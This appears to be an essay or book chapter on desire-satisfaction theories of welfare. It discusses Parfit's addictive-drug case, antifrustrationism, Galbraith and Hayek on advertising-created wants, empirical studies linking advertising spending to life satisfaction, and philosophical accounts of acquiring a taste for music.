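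### Counting only global desires

Parfit finds it implausible that the drug benefits you at all. Excluding any desire that a person would prefer not to have might fix the summative theory. But someone in great pain strongly wants to be out of that state, and would also prefer not to have this desire, because on Parfit's view the state wouldn't be painful if they didn't mind it. The revised theory would exclude this desire, and so imply that great pain can't be bad for them.

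He therefore prefers to count only global desires. You don't want to become an addict, and once you are one you want to be cured, so on a global theory the drug makes your life worse. The theory can leave out the daily desires because you already considered them when you decided that you didn't want to live like that.

Parfit also uses global desires to explain why fifty wonderful years would be better for him than an endless life that is barely worth living. On a summative theory, the small pleasures of the endless life eventually add up to more. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, defends the summative answer. A life twice as long and about 95 percent as good each year seems better than the original fifty years, and doubling the length again for a similar loss of quality seems better still. After about ninety such steps, each year is only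 1 percent as good as at the start. If every step is an improvement, the last life must be better than the first. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must identify a step that made things worse, or deny that a series of improvements always leads to something better.

It is also hard to say which desires are global. Heathwood notes that even an ambition as big as Parfit's hope of becoming a philosopher isn't about his whole life. On the other hand, an addict's desire for this morning's injection might count as global, because the injection is part of her life and she can think of it as a whole.

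Global theories face a more serious problem if the drug changes global desires too. Parfit assumes that you will always regret being an addict, but the man could add a second ingredient that makes you very glad to be one. Parfit holds that a theory of welfare should look at the desires you would have in each of the lives open to you, and that the best life is the one in which you would have the strongest desires fulfilled. If your desire to be an addict would have a strength of 50 with the drug, and your desire not to be one would have a strength of 2 without it, a global theory now seems to favour the drug. Voorhoeve finds a similar difficulty in judging a person's welfare partly by whether she has the preferences she wants to have, because which preferences she wants to have can also change.

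### Satisfying desires and making satisfied desires

The political philosopher John Rawls complained that people who care only about satisfying desires must be ready to abandon their attachments and loyalties whenever new ones promise more satisfaction. Barry (1989), in *Utilitarianism and Preference Change*, replied that Rawls misunderstood why satisfying desires is good. It is good because people get the things they actually want. Barry compared this with a view about population, on which it is good to make people happy but neither good nor bad to make more happy people. Similarly, one can favour satisfying desires and be neutral about creating desires in order to satisfy them.

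He illustrates this with a film in which an unsuccessful songwriter asks the Devil to make him a success. The Devil puts him in the body of a rock star, while somebody else takes over his old life and lives with his wife. The songwriter complains that this isn't what he bargained for, and Barry agrees, because the songwriter had wanted everything to stay the same except that his songs would be hits.

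Philosophers now call a desire theory proactive if it counts gaining a new satisfied desire as a benefit, and reactive if it counts only the satisfaction of desires that a person already has. Proactive theories have some intuitive support. Introducing a friend to a dish he comes to love seems good for him, and a person who cares about very little seems to be missing something. A proactive theory can also easily explain why death is bad for a carefree teenager, even though she doesn't yet want most of the things she would have enjoyed at forty.

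Parfit's drug counts in favour of the reactive kind, and so does the philosopher Connie Rosati's idea that what is good for a person has to suit her. Hypnosis or indoctrination may make someone care about things she would never have cared about otherwise. Rosati thinks these things don't suit her, because somebody has changed her to fit them.

The reactive view is surprisingly hard to turn into a theory. Suppose a hypnotist makes Nora want a ukulele. Now that she wants one, it is hard to deny that getting one would be good for her. Suppose also that her aunt knew about the hypnotist's plan but couldn't stop him. If the aunt orders a ukulele to arrive in time, she seems to do Nora a favour. So Nora's new desire has to count. But if it counts, the hypnotist has given Nora an extra satisfied desire, so he seems to have benefited her after all.

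A theory could exclude desires with the wrong kind of cause, but then the ukulele would not benefit Nora even once she wanted it. If the theory excluded future desires, people would gain nothing by saving for an old age they don't yet care about. It could also assess every life Nora might have led by the desires she actually has. She would then have been just as well off with a ukulele and no hypnosis, which implies that she would have benefited from an instrument she had no interest in.

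A more ingenious solution is to make benefit depend on who is judging. The desire doesn't count for the hypnotist while he is deciding whether to create it, but it does count for anyone who has no control over his decision. The aunt can then do Nora a favour, while the hypnotist can't claim to have done her one. However, Nora has no control over the decision either, so she should look forward to the hypnosis as a benefit even though the hypnotist shouldn't see it as one. It is odd that how well Nora's life goes could depend on who is judging it.

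Perhaps the reactive view is better as a view about how to treat people. Nora could then complain about what the hypnotist did even if he improved her life, though a large enough benefit might outweigh her complaint.

### Antifrustrationism

A simpler way to avoid the man's conclusion is to deny that satisfied desires are ever a gain. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference at all, and calls this view antifrustrationism.

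Fehige asks readers to imagine painting the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and giving Kate a pill that makes her want it to be red. This hardly seems to do Kate a favour. If it doesn't, a new desire and its satisfaction together add nothing to her life. But leaving the tree green after giving her the pill would be bad for her. The simplest explanation is that frustrating a desire is bad and satisfying it only avoids that. The philosopher Peter Singer compares this to a ledger in which creating a desire enters a debt and satisfying it cancels the debt but adds no credit.

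This also explains what happened to Nora. The hypnotist gave her a debt, and her aunt's present cancelled it. Only the aunt did her a favour, even though the hypnotist is the reason she now has a ukulele she wants.

Kate's case may not support such a general conclusion, because hardly anyone cares what colour that tree is. If the pill made her love the sight of red trees and she walked past this one every day, it would be less obvious that she had gained nothing. The friend with the new favourite dish also started with no desire for it, and most people think he gained something.

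The main drawback of antifrustrationism is that no satisfied desire can make a life better than a life with no desires. Suppose a woman has a thousand satisfied desires of strength 10 and one frustrated desire of strength 1. Her life scores 9,999 on a summative theory. On antifrustrationism it scores −1, which is worse than never having been born, which scores zero. Even if she got everything she wanted, her life would only be as good as never having been born. Fehige accepts this, but most people would take it as a reason to reject the theory.

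A more moderate view is that pleasure makes a life better but satisfying desires doesn't. The woman's life could then be well worth living, while Parfit's drug would still not benefit you, because the injections aren't pleasant. But this view conflicts with Fehige's assumption that only preferences matter, and it leaves open whether a pleasant version of the drug would be good for you.

### Desires that appeal to the person

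Heathwood defends the summative theory partly by doubting that Parfit's case is possible. You are supposed to want the injection very strongly, know that you are getting it, and still want it as you get it, yet feel no pleasure. This is hard to imagine, and it conflicts with Parfit's own suggestion that an experience is pleasant when the person having it wants it. If the injections are pleasant, the man has done something like introducing you to coffee. Coffee drinkers crave coffee every morning and get it, and few people think this harms them if their supply is steady.

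The word "addict" may also be misleading, since addictions normally cause distress or serious trouble and this drug causes neither. The drug still differs from coffee in that you would rather not be addicted to it. Heathwood compares this to a person with a strict religious upbringing who enjoys harmless pleasures but wishes they didn't. It would be best to lose the wish, and second best to enjoy the pleasures despite it. The comparison works if you object to the drug only out of squeamishness, but less well if you object to needing something that another person can withhold. That worry is sensible even when the drug is harmless.

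If the injections really give no pleasure, the summative theory needs another answer. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes two senses of wanting. In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get. In the other sense, she wants what genuinely attracts her and she looks forward to with some enthusiasm. A smoker who is quitting, for example, may resist cigarettes all month because, in the behavioural sense, he most wants not to smoke. He gets what he wants in that sense every day but is still miserable, because cigarettes appeal to him and not smoking doesn't.

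Heathwood argues that only the satisfaction of desires that involve genuine attraction makes a life go better. If so, an addict who takes the drug each morning without enthusiasm gains nothing from it. He resembles a man, imagined by the philosopher Warren Quinn, who is in a strange state that makes him turn on every radio he sees. Nobody would think turning on each radio improves his life. Under this rule, the 146,000 points in the table fall to zero, but satisfied desires can still add value in other cases.

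This seems a better explanation of Parfit's case than antifrustrationism, since it doesn't imply that the best possible life is no better than none. But it doesn't settle whether creating desires is a benefit in general. If the drug makes the injections genuinely attractive, the whole benefit returns, even if you still wish you weren't an addict. Heathwood accepts this. (Whether a person can crave something intensely while barely enjoying it is partly a question for psychology, and it comes up again with AI companions.)

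### Changing desires to fit the world

The drug comes with a new supply that satisfies the new desire. Someone could also leave the world as it is and replace people's desires with ones that are already satisfied. *Hidden Desires* (Yu, 2022) discusses Dorsey's example of Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to become an astronaut and will become one if she takes a last set of tests. She could instead take a pill that permanently replaces this desire with an equally strong desire to be an Air Force pilot, which she already is. A summative theory seems to imply that she should be neutral between the tests and the pill, but most people think she should take the tests.

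Yu argues that readers reach this verdict because they assume Faith has desires the example doesn't mention. She probably wants to keep the ambitions that make her who she is, doesn't want a pill to alter her mind, and wants her life to be meaningful. Suppose her desire to be an astronaut has a strength of 5, and one hidden desire has a strength of 3. If she takes the tests, she satisfies both and scores 8. If she takes the pill, she satisfies a new desire of strength 5 but frustrates the hidden one, so she scores 2.

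The pill might also create a desire to have her mind altered, with a strength of 3. This cancels the frustration and brings the pill's score to 5, still below 8. If the new desire had a strength of 6, both options would score 8 and the theory would be neutral again. Yu admits this and considers it an acceptable drawback, because Faith might still have other reasons to refuse, such as self-respect. But a pill that can replace a lifelong ambition could presumably create a desire of strength 7, and then the theory would imply that she should take it.

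Hidden desires may explain why readers dislike the offer in Parfit's case. They imagine being injected themselves, and their own wish not to have a stranger alter their minds may be much stronger than the mild regret Parfit describes. If that wish had a strength of more than 5 and were counted every day, it would reverse the sum. It can't do so for a person who has no such wish, or who loses it at the first injection.

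Dorsey's own solution is that people have reasons of self-interest to get what they want, but none to change what they want. This gives the right answer for Faith but rules out too much. Yu describes a man who badly wants to be taller. Nothing can make him grow, so he would be much better off if he came to want to be the height he is.

Heathwood goes further and accepts that even completely replacing someone's desires could be good for them. In one example, a billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeal to you, and a pill that will gradually make you want them and stop missing your old life. If you accepted, more of your desires would be satisfied than if you stayed. Heathwood thinks the new life would be better for you, but he would turn it down and doesn't think refusing is irrational. On this view, people can reasonably care about their friends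 and projects more than about having the best life available to them. That seems right, though it means that an offer being better for you isn't always a sufficient reason to accept it.

The same question arises when one person changes another's desires. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Alexandra Zinke imagines a teenager who is desperate to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. Her parents can't make the wish come true, so it seems right for them to encourage an interest in painting or sport. Or a couple might have money for only one honeymoon, but he wants the sea and she wants the mountains. A friend who got one of them excited about the other's choice would help them both.

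It is harder to accept a machine that deletes every unsatisfied preference and creates very strong preferences for whatever is already true. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, a woman plugged into the machine would be delighted that it did. A wish to be left alone wouldn't protect her, because the machine could remove that wish before changing anything else. Zinke notes that if preference satisfaction is all that matters, everyone should plug in and plug in everyone else.

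Zinke considers a rule that would allow the parents' encouragement but not the machine. Under this rule, people should first try to satisfy someone's existing preferences, and should change them only when satisfying them is impossible. But a theory that values only satisfied preferences gives no reason to put existing ones first. That reason would probably have to come from the value of autonomy or of remaining the same person. The rule also depends on who decides what is impossible, and whoever wants to change someone's preferences may also control whether they can be satisfied.

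## Advertising that creates the demand it serves

The man with the addictive drug creates a desire and then satisfies it. Advertisers try to do something similar to millions of people. In "The Dependence Effect", a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (Galbraith, 1958), the American economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that production can't be justified by the wants it satisfies if it also creates those wants. He thought this undermined a standard argument for economic growth, that a country should produce more goods because people urgently want them.

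### The demons and the doctor

Galbraith imagines a man attacked each morning by demons that give him a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware, chamber pots or orange squash. If he can't help having the demons, it makes sense to find him the goods, however odd they are. But if he cultivated the demons himself, and everything he buys stirs them up further, he might be better off with fewer demons. So the complaint is about where the wants come from, however silly they are.

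Production creates wants in two ways. People want what they see their neighbours have, and producers deliberately create wants through advertising and salesmanship. Galbraith calls this the dependence effect, and concludes that in a rich society we cannot assume that more production means more welfare. Welfare may stay the same, because the added production also creates more wants to satisfy.

Suppose the people in a town want 1,200 pairs of shoes a year and can get only 1,000. The factory makes 300 more pairs and advertises until people want 1,500, so they are still 200 pairs short. Antifrustrationists, who think only unsatisfied desires affect welfare, would conclude that the extra shoes have done nothing for the town. If satisfied desires add to welfare, the town has gained a good deal. But on either theory, the shortage is poor evidence that the town needs a bigger factory, since advertising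 could recreate it after every expansion. This seems to be the most defensible version of the argument.

Galbraith compares economists who overlook how advertising creates demand to a man who keeps collecting money for hospital beds while the town doctor knocks down pedestrians to fill them. Every injured pedestrian does need a bed, so the comparison works even if people benefit from getting what they have come to want.

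He also argues, less convincingly, that a want can't be very urgent if advertising can shape it, because a hungry man doesn't need anyone to tell him he needs food. That is true of hunger, but a woman who has always seen badly may not want glasses until somebody tells her they exist, and her want is still quite urgent.

### Hayek's reply

The economist Friedrich Hayek, a leading defender of free markets, answered in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He agrees that people wouldn't want most of what they buy if nobody produced it. The only innate wants are probably for food, shelter and sex, and people learn the rest from one another. But he denies that this makes the learned wants unimportant. Nobody wanted novels before there were any, and Hayek says his own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope didn't originate with him. Schools try to give children a taste for literature,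 and employ writers to help. If wants were unimportant whenever the process that satisfies them also creates them, literature would be worthless.

Hayek also thinks that Galbraith goes from saying that production influences wants to suggesting that producers determine them. Each producer would like to determine what people want, but its efforts compete with those of other producers and with many other influences. Even someone under pressure from only one producer would soon learn from the example of other consumers. Hayek grants that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could decide what its customers will want.

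This defeats the claim, which Galbraith does make, that an urgent want must be "original with himself", meaning with the person who has it. If that were true, hardly any want would be urgent. Many people also find Hayek's example persuasive because they already think literature is good for readers, and they don't think so just because readers want it. They could point to what readers get out of it and how sorry they would be to lose it. The example shows that a want created by its supplier can be worth satisfying. It doesn't show that the want is evidence of this, and it gives no help in judging a new detergent. (Learning to enjoy music raises the same question about cultivated tastes.)

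The reply also mostly leaves out the producer's financial interest in the want. A teacher who gets a class to enjoy Trollope usually earns nothing when students buy more of his novels, so she has no financial reason to prefer Trollope to a library book on birds. A firm pays for whatever advertising brings in more than it costs. It has some reason to please buyers, because it wants them to come back, but this reason is weaker for things people buy once or can't easily judge.

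Competition solves only part of this problem. Rival carmakers may cancel out each other's claims about which car is best while all encouraging people to want a car. Sellers of bicycles and train tickets counter that message, but hardly anyone makes money by persuading people to be content with what they own. Advertising can therefore shift people's wants towards things someone can sell at a profit, even if no single firm determines what anyone wants. A personalised feed, where one company selects what each user sees, comes closer to the case that Hayek concedes.

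Hayek reads Galbraith's book as arguing that rich countries need more public services rather than more private goods, and he worries that this argument will be used to justify forcing people to spend their income on things Galbraith approves of. Hayek is right that the dependence effect can't justify this by itself. Even if advertising makes people's demand for cars a poor guide to their welfare, it doesn't follow that a new park would do them more good.

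### What the buyer gains

In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) imagines staying up late watching television advertisements until he wants nothing more than a vacuum cleaner that cuts hair. If he stops wanting it as soon as it arrives, he gains nothing, because on his version of the desire theory, getting something benefits a person only while they still want it. He thinks this usually happens with wants that come only from clever marketing, though he gives no evidence. If he is glad to have the device and stays glad, it benefits him, however he came to want it. If he likes it but couldn't afford it, buying it may still be bad for him overall, because he will have to go without other things.

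Heathwood and Galbraith can both be right. Once the advertisements have made someone want the device, having it may be better for him than not having it. It doesn't follow that the advertisements and the device together left him better off than if he had gone to bed early. The firm acts as both Nora's hypnotist and her aunt, and it is easy to credit it for satisfying the desire while forgetting that it also created it.

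### Improvement when preferences change

If preferences change with what people consume, it is hard to say whether years of buying new things have made anyone better off. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker compares using such preferences to judge welfare to measuring tables with a rod whose length changes depending on the table. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), he argues that preferences can still be a useful measure if people know how they change.

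Von Weizsäcker uses "adaptive" in a narrower sense than most philosophers. Suppose a woman living in Berlin would rather live in Paris. Her preferences are adaptive in his sense if she would still prefer Paris to Berlin after moving there and getting used to it, and if the same holds for every other change she would welcome. A man who always wants to live in whichever city he isn't in has preferences that change with his situation, but they aren't adaptive in this sense. He would welcome two moves that together take him back to where he started. Preferences that never change do count as adaptive.

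With convenient numbers, his example with two goods is simple arithmetic. A woman is used to getting *a* loaves of bread and *b* kilos of potatoes a month. She judges any basket of *x* loaves and *y* kilos by the sum *a/x* + *b/y*, where lower is better. Her usual basket always scores 2, so she welcomes any basket that scores less. She starts with 8 loaves and 2 kilos, and gets fully used to each new basket before the next offer.

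| What she is used to | What she is offered | Score of the offer | Loaves × kilos in the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 loaves, 2 kilos | 6 loaves, 4 kilos | 1.83 | 24 |
| 6 loaves, 4 kilos | 5 loaves, 6 kilos | 1.87 | 30 |
| 5 loaves, 6 kilos | 4 loaves, 9 kilos | 1.92 | 36 |

She welcomes all three changes. At the start, she would have refused to go straight to 4 loaves and 9 kilos, because that basket would have scored 2.22. But no series of welcome changes can take her back to where she began. When two positive numbers add up to less than 2, their product is less than 1, so *a* × *b* must be less than *x* × *y*. Every change she welcomes therefore increases the number of loaves times the number of kilos, so that number can't return to its starting value of 16.

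Von Weizsäcker proves that, under certain conditions, adaptive preferences rule out circles like this more generally. For example, people must always prefer having more, and their rankings mustn't jump when a basket or their habits change slightly. Without such conditions, circles are possible. Someone in Berlin might rank Paris first, Berlin second and Rome third. In Paris she might rank Rome first, Paris second and Berlin third, and in Rome, Berlin first, Rome second and Paris third. Her preferences are adaptive, because after each move she prefers her new city to the one she left, but three moves, each to her first choice, bring her back to Berlin.

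If there are no circles, and what people eventually buy at given prices doesn't depend on their earlier habits, an index like loaves times kilos always exists. One basket has a higher index than another exactly when a person could reach it from the other by welcome steps. This gives "improvement" a definite meaning even though preferences keep changing. It also avoids one of Sen's problems. If a shortage forces the woman to live on less bread and she gets used to it, her later contentment doesn't make the loss an improvement, because she didn't welcome it when it happened.

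The index shows where a series of welcome steps can lead, not how well a person's life is going. To connect the two, von Weizsäcker assumes that people would choose a series of improvements over staying as they are, even knowing that their preferences will change. This is believable for a rising income but less so when each step is another drink, and he notes himself that people who drank as adolescents tend to like alcohol as adults. The theorem also doesn't depend on who makes the offers. A potato seller who knew that the woman would refuse 4 loaves and 9 kilos could still lead her to that combination by making the offers in the right order.

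Von Weizsäcker also hopes to account for products that most people would reject in advance but approve of later. He says the Prussian kings had to work hard to get their subjects to eat potatoes, but the subjects then came to prefer them. A drug that made people glad to be addicted would also win their approval only afterwards.

His model covers only the effects of a person's own past consumption, and he leaves the influence of other people for later work, so it doesn't apply directly to advertising. If advertisements make people dissatisfied with last year's phone, they may stop favouring what they have. A series of purchases, each of which they welcomed, could then bring them back to what they had at the start.

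### Advertising and life satisfaction

Michel, Sovinsky and colleagues (2019), in *Advertising as a Major Source of Human Dissatisfaction*, tested whether people become less satisfied when their country advertises more. They used surveys from 1980 to 2011 in which slightly more than 900,000 people in 27 European countries rated their satisfaction with their lives from 1 to 4, and matched the answers with each country's yearly spending on advertising. They adjusted for fixed differences between countries, for changes common to all of them in a given year, and for factors such as age, marriage, unemployment and national income.

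When advertising spending rose, life satisfaction tended to fall over the next few years. Michel and colleagues estimate that doubling the spending would be associated with a drop of about 3 percent, or 0.09 points. This estimate uses an approximation that works best for small changes, and an exact calculation from the same coefficient gives about 0.07 points. By comparison, unemployment is associated with a drop of 0.38 points. The result held when they controlled for national income in the two previous years, to check whether advertising was only reflecting booms and recessions. They also found no sign that earlier changes in satisfaction led firms to advertise more.

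Everyone in a country in a given year has the same figure for advertising, so the large sample provides at most 837 combinations of country and year to compare. Something else that changed over the same years, such as easier consumer credit, might have affected both advertising and satisfaction, and Michel and colleagues say they can't give their results a strict causal interpretation. The link was large and statistically significant for newspapers and magazines, but not for television, radio or cinema. The breakdown has no category for online advertising, and the data end in 2011.

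By contrast, *Understanding the relationship between advertising spending and happiness at the country level* (Griffith, Lee and Yalcinkaya, 2023) found that higher spending went with greater happiness across 34 countries over nine years. Griffith suggests that advertising mostly helps people find things they can use, such as dandruff shampoo for people with dandruff. *Texas A&M Professor Finds Correlation Between Advertising And Happiness* (Texas A&M University, 2022) reports that the link was weaker where regulation was lax. This fits Griffith's explanation, since misleading advertisements don't help people choose.

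*A Longitudinal Examination of the Relationship Between National-Level Per Capita Advertising Expenditure* (Wiles, Janani and colleagues, 2024) covered 76 countries from 2006 to 2019. Like the European study, it compared each country with itself over time, but it found that satisfaction was higher when advertising spending per person was higher. Two experiments suggested that this was because advertising makes people less uncertain about what to buy. Another experiment and some further analyses suggested that advertising can also make people more materialistic, which can weaken or even reverse the positive link, depending on factors such as culture, income and how unequal people feel their society is.

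The two studies that compared each country with itself over time covered different countries and mostly different years, so both results could be correct for their own samples. Together they provide little evidence that advertising makes people everywhere less satisfied.

None of these studies measured whether advertising created the wants that people then satisfied. The result closest to the dependence effect comes from the European data. When Michel and colleagues took advertising into account, the estimated benefit of higher national income tended to grow. One would expect this if growth makes people more satisfied but also brings more advertising, which cancels out part of the gain. But lower satisfaction wouldn't prove that advertising had made people worse off, since the women in Andhra Pradesh also became less content when a programme taught them to want clean water.

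## Learning to enjoy music

A piano teacher creates a desire and then helps to satisfy it, much as an advertiser does, and she may charge for both. Suppose Hannah starts lessons at eight because her parents insist. By sixteen she loves Schubert, plays most evenings and saves up for concert tickets. Hardly anyone would say that her teacher had harmed her, or that the lessons and the music together had left her no better off. Hayek relied on a similar judgement about literature when he defended learned wants, but he didn't explain why it was right.

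### Experienced judges

One explanation is that Hannah has acquired a taste for something better. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that one pleasure is more desirable than another if nearly everyone who has experienced both clearly prefers it, and not because they feel morally obliged to. By this test, if people who know both Schubert and advertising jingles prefer Schubert, her teacher has introduced her to a better pleasure.

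It is hard to say who counts as a judge. Suppose 100 children start the piano and 70 give it up within three years. Of the 30 who carry on, 27 grow up to say that classical music is one of the best things in their lives. That is 90 percent of those who stayed, but only 27 percent of those who started if none of the others agree. Mill could answer that the others stopped too early to know what they were missing. That may be true, but a wine merchant could say the same about customers who dislike his most expensive bottles, whether or not the wine is good.

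Mill also thought that people easily lose the capacity for higher pleasures if they don't use it. Someone who once loved music and now prefers cards may therefore no longer be a competent judge, which lets Mill discount a preference that counts against his view. Training can also spoil simpler pleasures. A conservatory graduate who winces at pop songs is a poor judge of how much other people enjoy them.

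### Does exposure make people like anything?

Trained listeners may prefer Schubert only because they have heard so much of him. Repeated exposure to something tends to make people like it more, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) describes a 2003 study by the psychologist James Cutting. He briefly showed students some famous Impressionist paintings and some lesser-known ones, with the lesser-known ones appearing four times as often. Afterwards, these students preferred the lesser-known paintings more often than students who hadn't seen any of them. Cutting concluded that exposure explains a lot about which paintings become famous. If exposure had the same effect on liking for all music, Mill's judges would approve of whatever their teachers had played to them.

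Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013), in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, tested whether repeated exposure also makes people like bad paintings more. They repeatedly showed people paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected English painter, and Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work one reviewer called a kitsch crime against aesthetics. Participants liked Kinkade's paintings less after the repeated showings, but their liking for Millais's didn't fall. Meskin and colleagues infer that the effect of exposure depends on a painting's quality. On this reading, seeing a painting again gives people another chance to notice how good or bad it is.

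One bad painter is weak evidence, and Kinkade differs from Millais in more than quality. Repetition might also strengthen a dislike that people already have. In *Mere Exposure Makes Negative Pictures Less Likeable*, Pestonji-Dixon and Graf (2018) showed 115 participants pictures subliminally and then asked them to rate how repulsive various pictures were. Participants found unpleasant pictures more repulsive if they had been exposed to them before, even though subliminal exposure gave them no chance to study the pictures for faults. Meskin and colleagues reply that Kinkade's paintings aren't "negative" in psychologists' usual sense. That seems right, since he painted them to please people.

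They also mention considering the painter Armen Eloyan for a follow-up experiment, but dropping him because they came to like his pictures. If researchers choose bad art by leaving out anything they come to like, they can't use what remains to test whether people come to like bad art.

The experiment is still some evidence that exposure alone wouldn't have made Hannah love just anything. It doesn't show that her love of Schubert came from noticing how good he is, because eight years of lessons also involve praise, explanation and a teacher she may want to please. Nanay argues in *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism* that findings about exposure, as they stand, don't rule out facts about aesthetic value either.

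### What parents should teach a child to want

The philosopher Richard Arneson defended a preference-based account of welfare around 1990 but later turned against the desire theory. One of his arguments is that if all that matters is how fully desires are satisfied, as a pure desire theory holds, parents should instil whatever desires are easiest to satisfy, regardless of what those desires are for. A young child has few settled desires about her adult life that could guide her parents instead.

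Suppose Hannah's parents could raise her to love either playing string quartets or watching the rain, and either desire would have a strength of 10. She would get to play on 60 days a year and be disappointed on 40, because quartets need three other people. They live in Manchester, so she would see rain on 150 days and miss it on 50. If each satisfied desire adds its strength to her welfare and each frustrated one subtracts it, quartets would add 200 a year and rain would add 1,000.

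Probably nobody can make a child care that much about rain, and music probably leads to many further desires. A defender of the theory could cite both points, but the case for music would then depend on psychology. If the parents could make her care that much about rain, the theory would still imply that they should. Antifrustrationism has an odder implication, which is that they should instil as few desires as possible. A reactive theory counts only the desires a person already has, so it gives them no reason to teach her to love anything new.

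Arneson's argument is a good reason to think some things are more worth wanting than others. But somebody has to say which things these are, and parents who are sure the violin is better than the drums may just be snobs. The better thing may also do a particular child little good. A girl who practises for ten years without ever enjoying it has spent a lot of time with great music, but it would be strange to say she has gained as much as Hannah.

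### The learner who asks for a new taste

Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, discusses people who set out to appreciate classical music before they can fully see its value. She calls this aspiration, the rational process by which someone works to care about something new. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, retells her example of two students in a music class and names them Brad and Jane. Brad wants a good grade and wouldn't mind getting it without learning to value music. Jane also wants a good grade but would refuse a shortcut that left her unable to appreciate music. She can't say exactly what she hopes to get from the class. She has to force herself to listen to symphonies, and may promise herself chocolate if she keeps going.

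Jane's reason for listening is hard to state. If she said she was listening because music is valuable in itself, she would be claiming to love it more than she does, but if she said it was for the grade, she would sound like Brad. Callard thinks she acts on a "proleptic" reason, which reflects both what appeals to her now and the person she is trying to become. She also argues that nobody could derive this reason from Jane's present desires, since learning to value something new isn't a way of satisfying the values one already has. If so, a theory of welfare that starts from Jane's present desires and corrects them for missing facts may leave out what she stands to gain.

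Katsafanas doubts that Jane needs a special kind of reason. He used to hate running, but he made himself do it because he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge. As it got easier, he noticed more to enjoy, and eventually he loved running itself. At each stage he had ordinary reasons to go on. Jane might have ordinary reasons too, such as respect for people who love music and curiosity about what they hear in it.

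On either account, Jane wanted the change before it happened. Even a reactive theory can therefore count her new love of music as a benefit, because acquiring it satisfies that desire. Her case differs from Nora's because Nora didn't ask the hypnotist for anything.

But people can work hard to acquire tastes that do them no good. A fourteen-year-old may teach himself to like cigarettes because the older boys who smoke seem so relaxed. Like Jane, he has only a vague idea of what he will get, and he puts up with some unpleasantness to get it. Katsafanas points out that Callard's aspirants all have models to follow. Advertisers are good at supplying models, so a taste may have begun with a seller even if the person sought it, which Hannah didn't.

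### Wanting to be someone who loves music

Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* distinguishes two kinds of preference. A person's limited preferences rank the situations she might be in while her tastes and values stay the same. Her extended preferences also rank the tastes and values themselves. In one example, two gourmands enjoy the same dishes equally, but one would gladly trade his taste for fine dining for a taste for music. A music teacher who helped him make this change could benefit him by his own standards, though the other gourmand would see the same change as a loss.

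Voorhoeve argues that a preference theory has to take extended preferences into account because people care about what they care about. An artist, for example, wants to go on appreciating art as well as to succeed. A person who ranked possible tastes only by how easily she could satisfy them would have no real commitment to any cause or relationship. A preference theorist can therefore partly answer Arneson by saying that Jane can refuse to trade music for rain because she wants to be someone who loves music.

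The answer stops working when extended preferences change as well. Voorhoeve gives the example of Paul, a struggling artist who rates possible lives from 0 to 1. He gives 1 to the best outcome, succeeding as an artist and still loving art, and 0 to the worst, struggling as an artist with a banker's tastes. He considers his present life as good as a gamble with an 80 percent chance of the best outcome and a 20 percent chance of the worst, so it scores 0.8. He gives only 0.3 to becoming a successful banker who no longer cares about art. But if he became that banker, he might think it was the best life he could have had and give it a 1.

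If we judge each life by the preferences Paul would have in it, becoming a banker raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. This ignores how much he now wants to remain someone who loves art. If we judge by his present preferences instead, he would be badly off as a banker, at 0.3, even though he would be happy and would no longer hold those preferences.

Averaging doesn't help much. Suppose Paul has an artist's preferences for 30 years and then a banker's for 10, and we measure his welfare by averaging how he rates a life under each set of preferences, weighted by time. Life as a banker scores 0.475. Going back to his old life scores at least 0.6, even if he rates it 0 as a banker. So he would supposedly be better off if somebody restored his love of art, even though he now sees no point in it. Voorhoeve concludes that preferences alone can't settle the matter. He suggests measuring welfare by a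 list of goods that people with different values can recognise, including whatever helps them keep or develop the tastes they want to have.

Hannah's case has the same structure as Paul's. At eight she doesn't want to become someone who loves Schubert, but at sixteen she would hate to stop being one. Her extended preferences favor the lessons only after the lessons have changed those preferences.

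### Fixed tastes and growing skill

The comparison is much easier if the standard stays the same. Voorhoeve imagines a woman who prefers fish when she plans her birthday dinner and steak by the time it arrives. She ranks possible lives throughout by how much pleasure they bring her, so she can easily tell which dinner is better for her by asking which one she will enjoy more.

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, try to describe all changes of taste in roughly this way. The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker say that his taste stays the same while his skill grows. In their model, people want music appreciation, which they produce from time and skill. Listening and education build the skill, which Stigler and Becker treat as a form of capital, like a carpenter's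 training.

Suppose an hour of listening gives Hannah one unit of appreciation when she is eight and four units when she is sixteen. A unit now takes her fifteen minutes instead of an hour, so she consumes more of it, just as people buy more strawberries when the price falls. Even if she cuts her listening from six hours a week to three, she goes from 6 units to 12. Early listening is also partly an investment, because it makes every later hour more rewarding.

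Heroin has the opposite effect to music in this model. Each dose makes the user worse at producing euphoria in future, so he may take more of the drug even as he gets less euphoria from it. Stigler and Becker can therefore call music a beneficial addiction and heroin a harmful one without saying that it is better to want music than heroin.

If this description is right, Hannah cared as much about appreciating music at eight as at sixteen but was bad at it, and her teacher improved her ability rather than creating a desire. We can then judge both ages by the same set of preferences, and the lessons count as a benefit for the same reason cookery lessons would.

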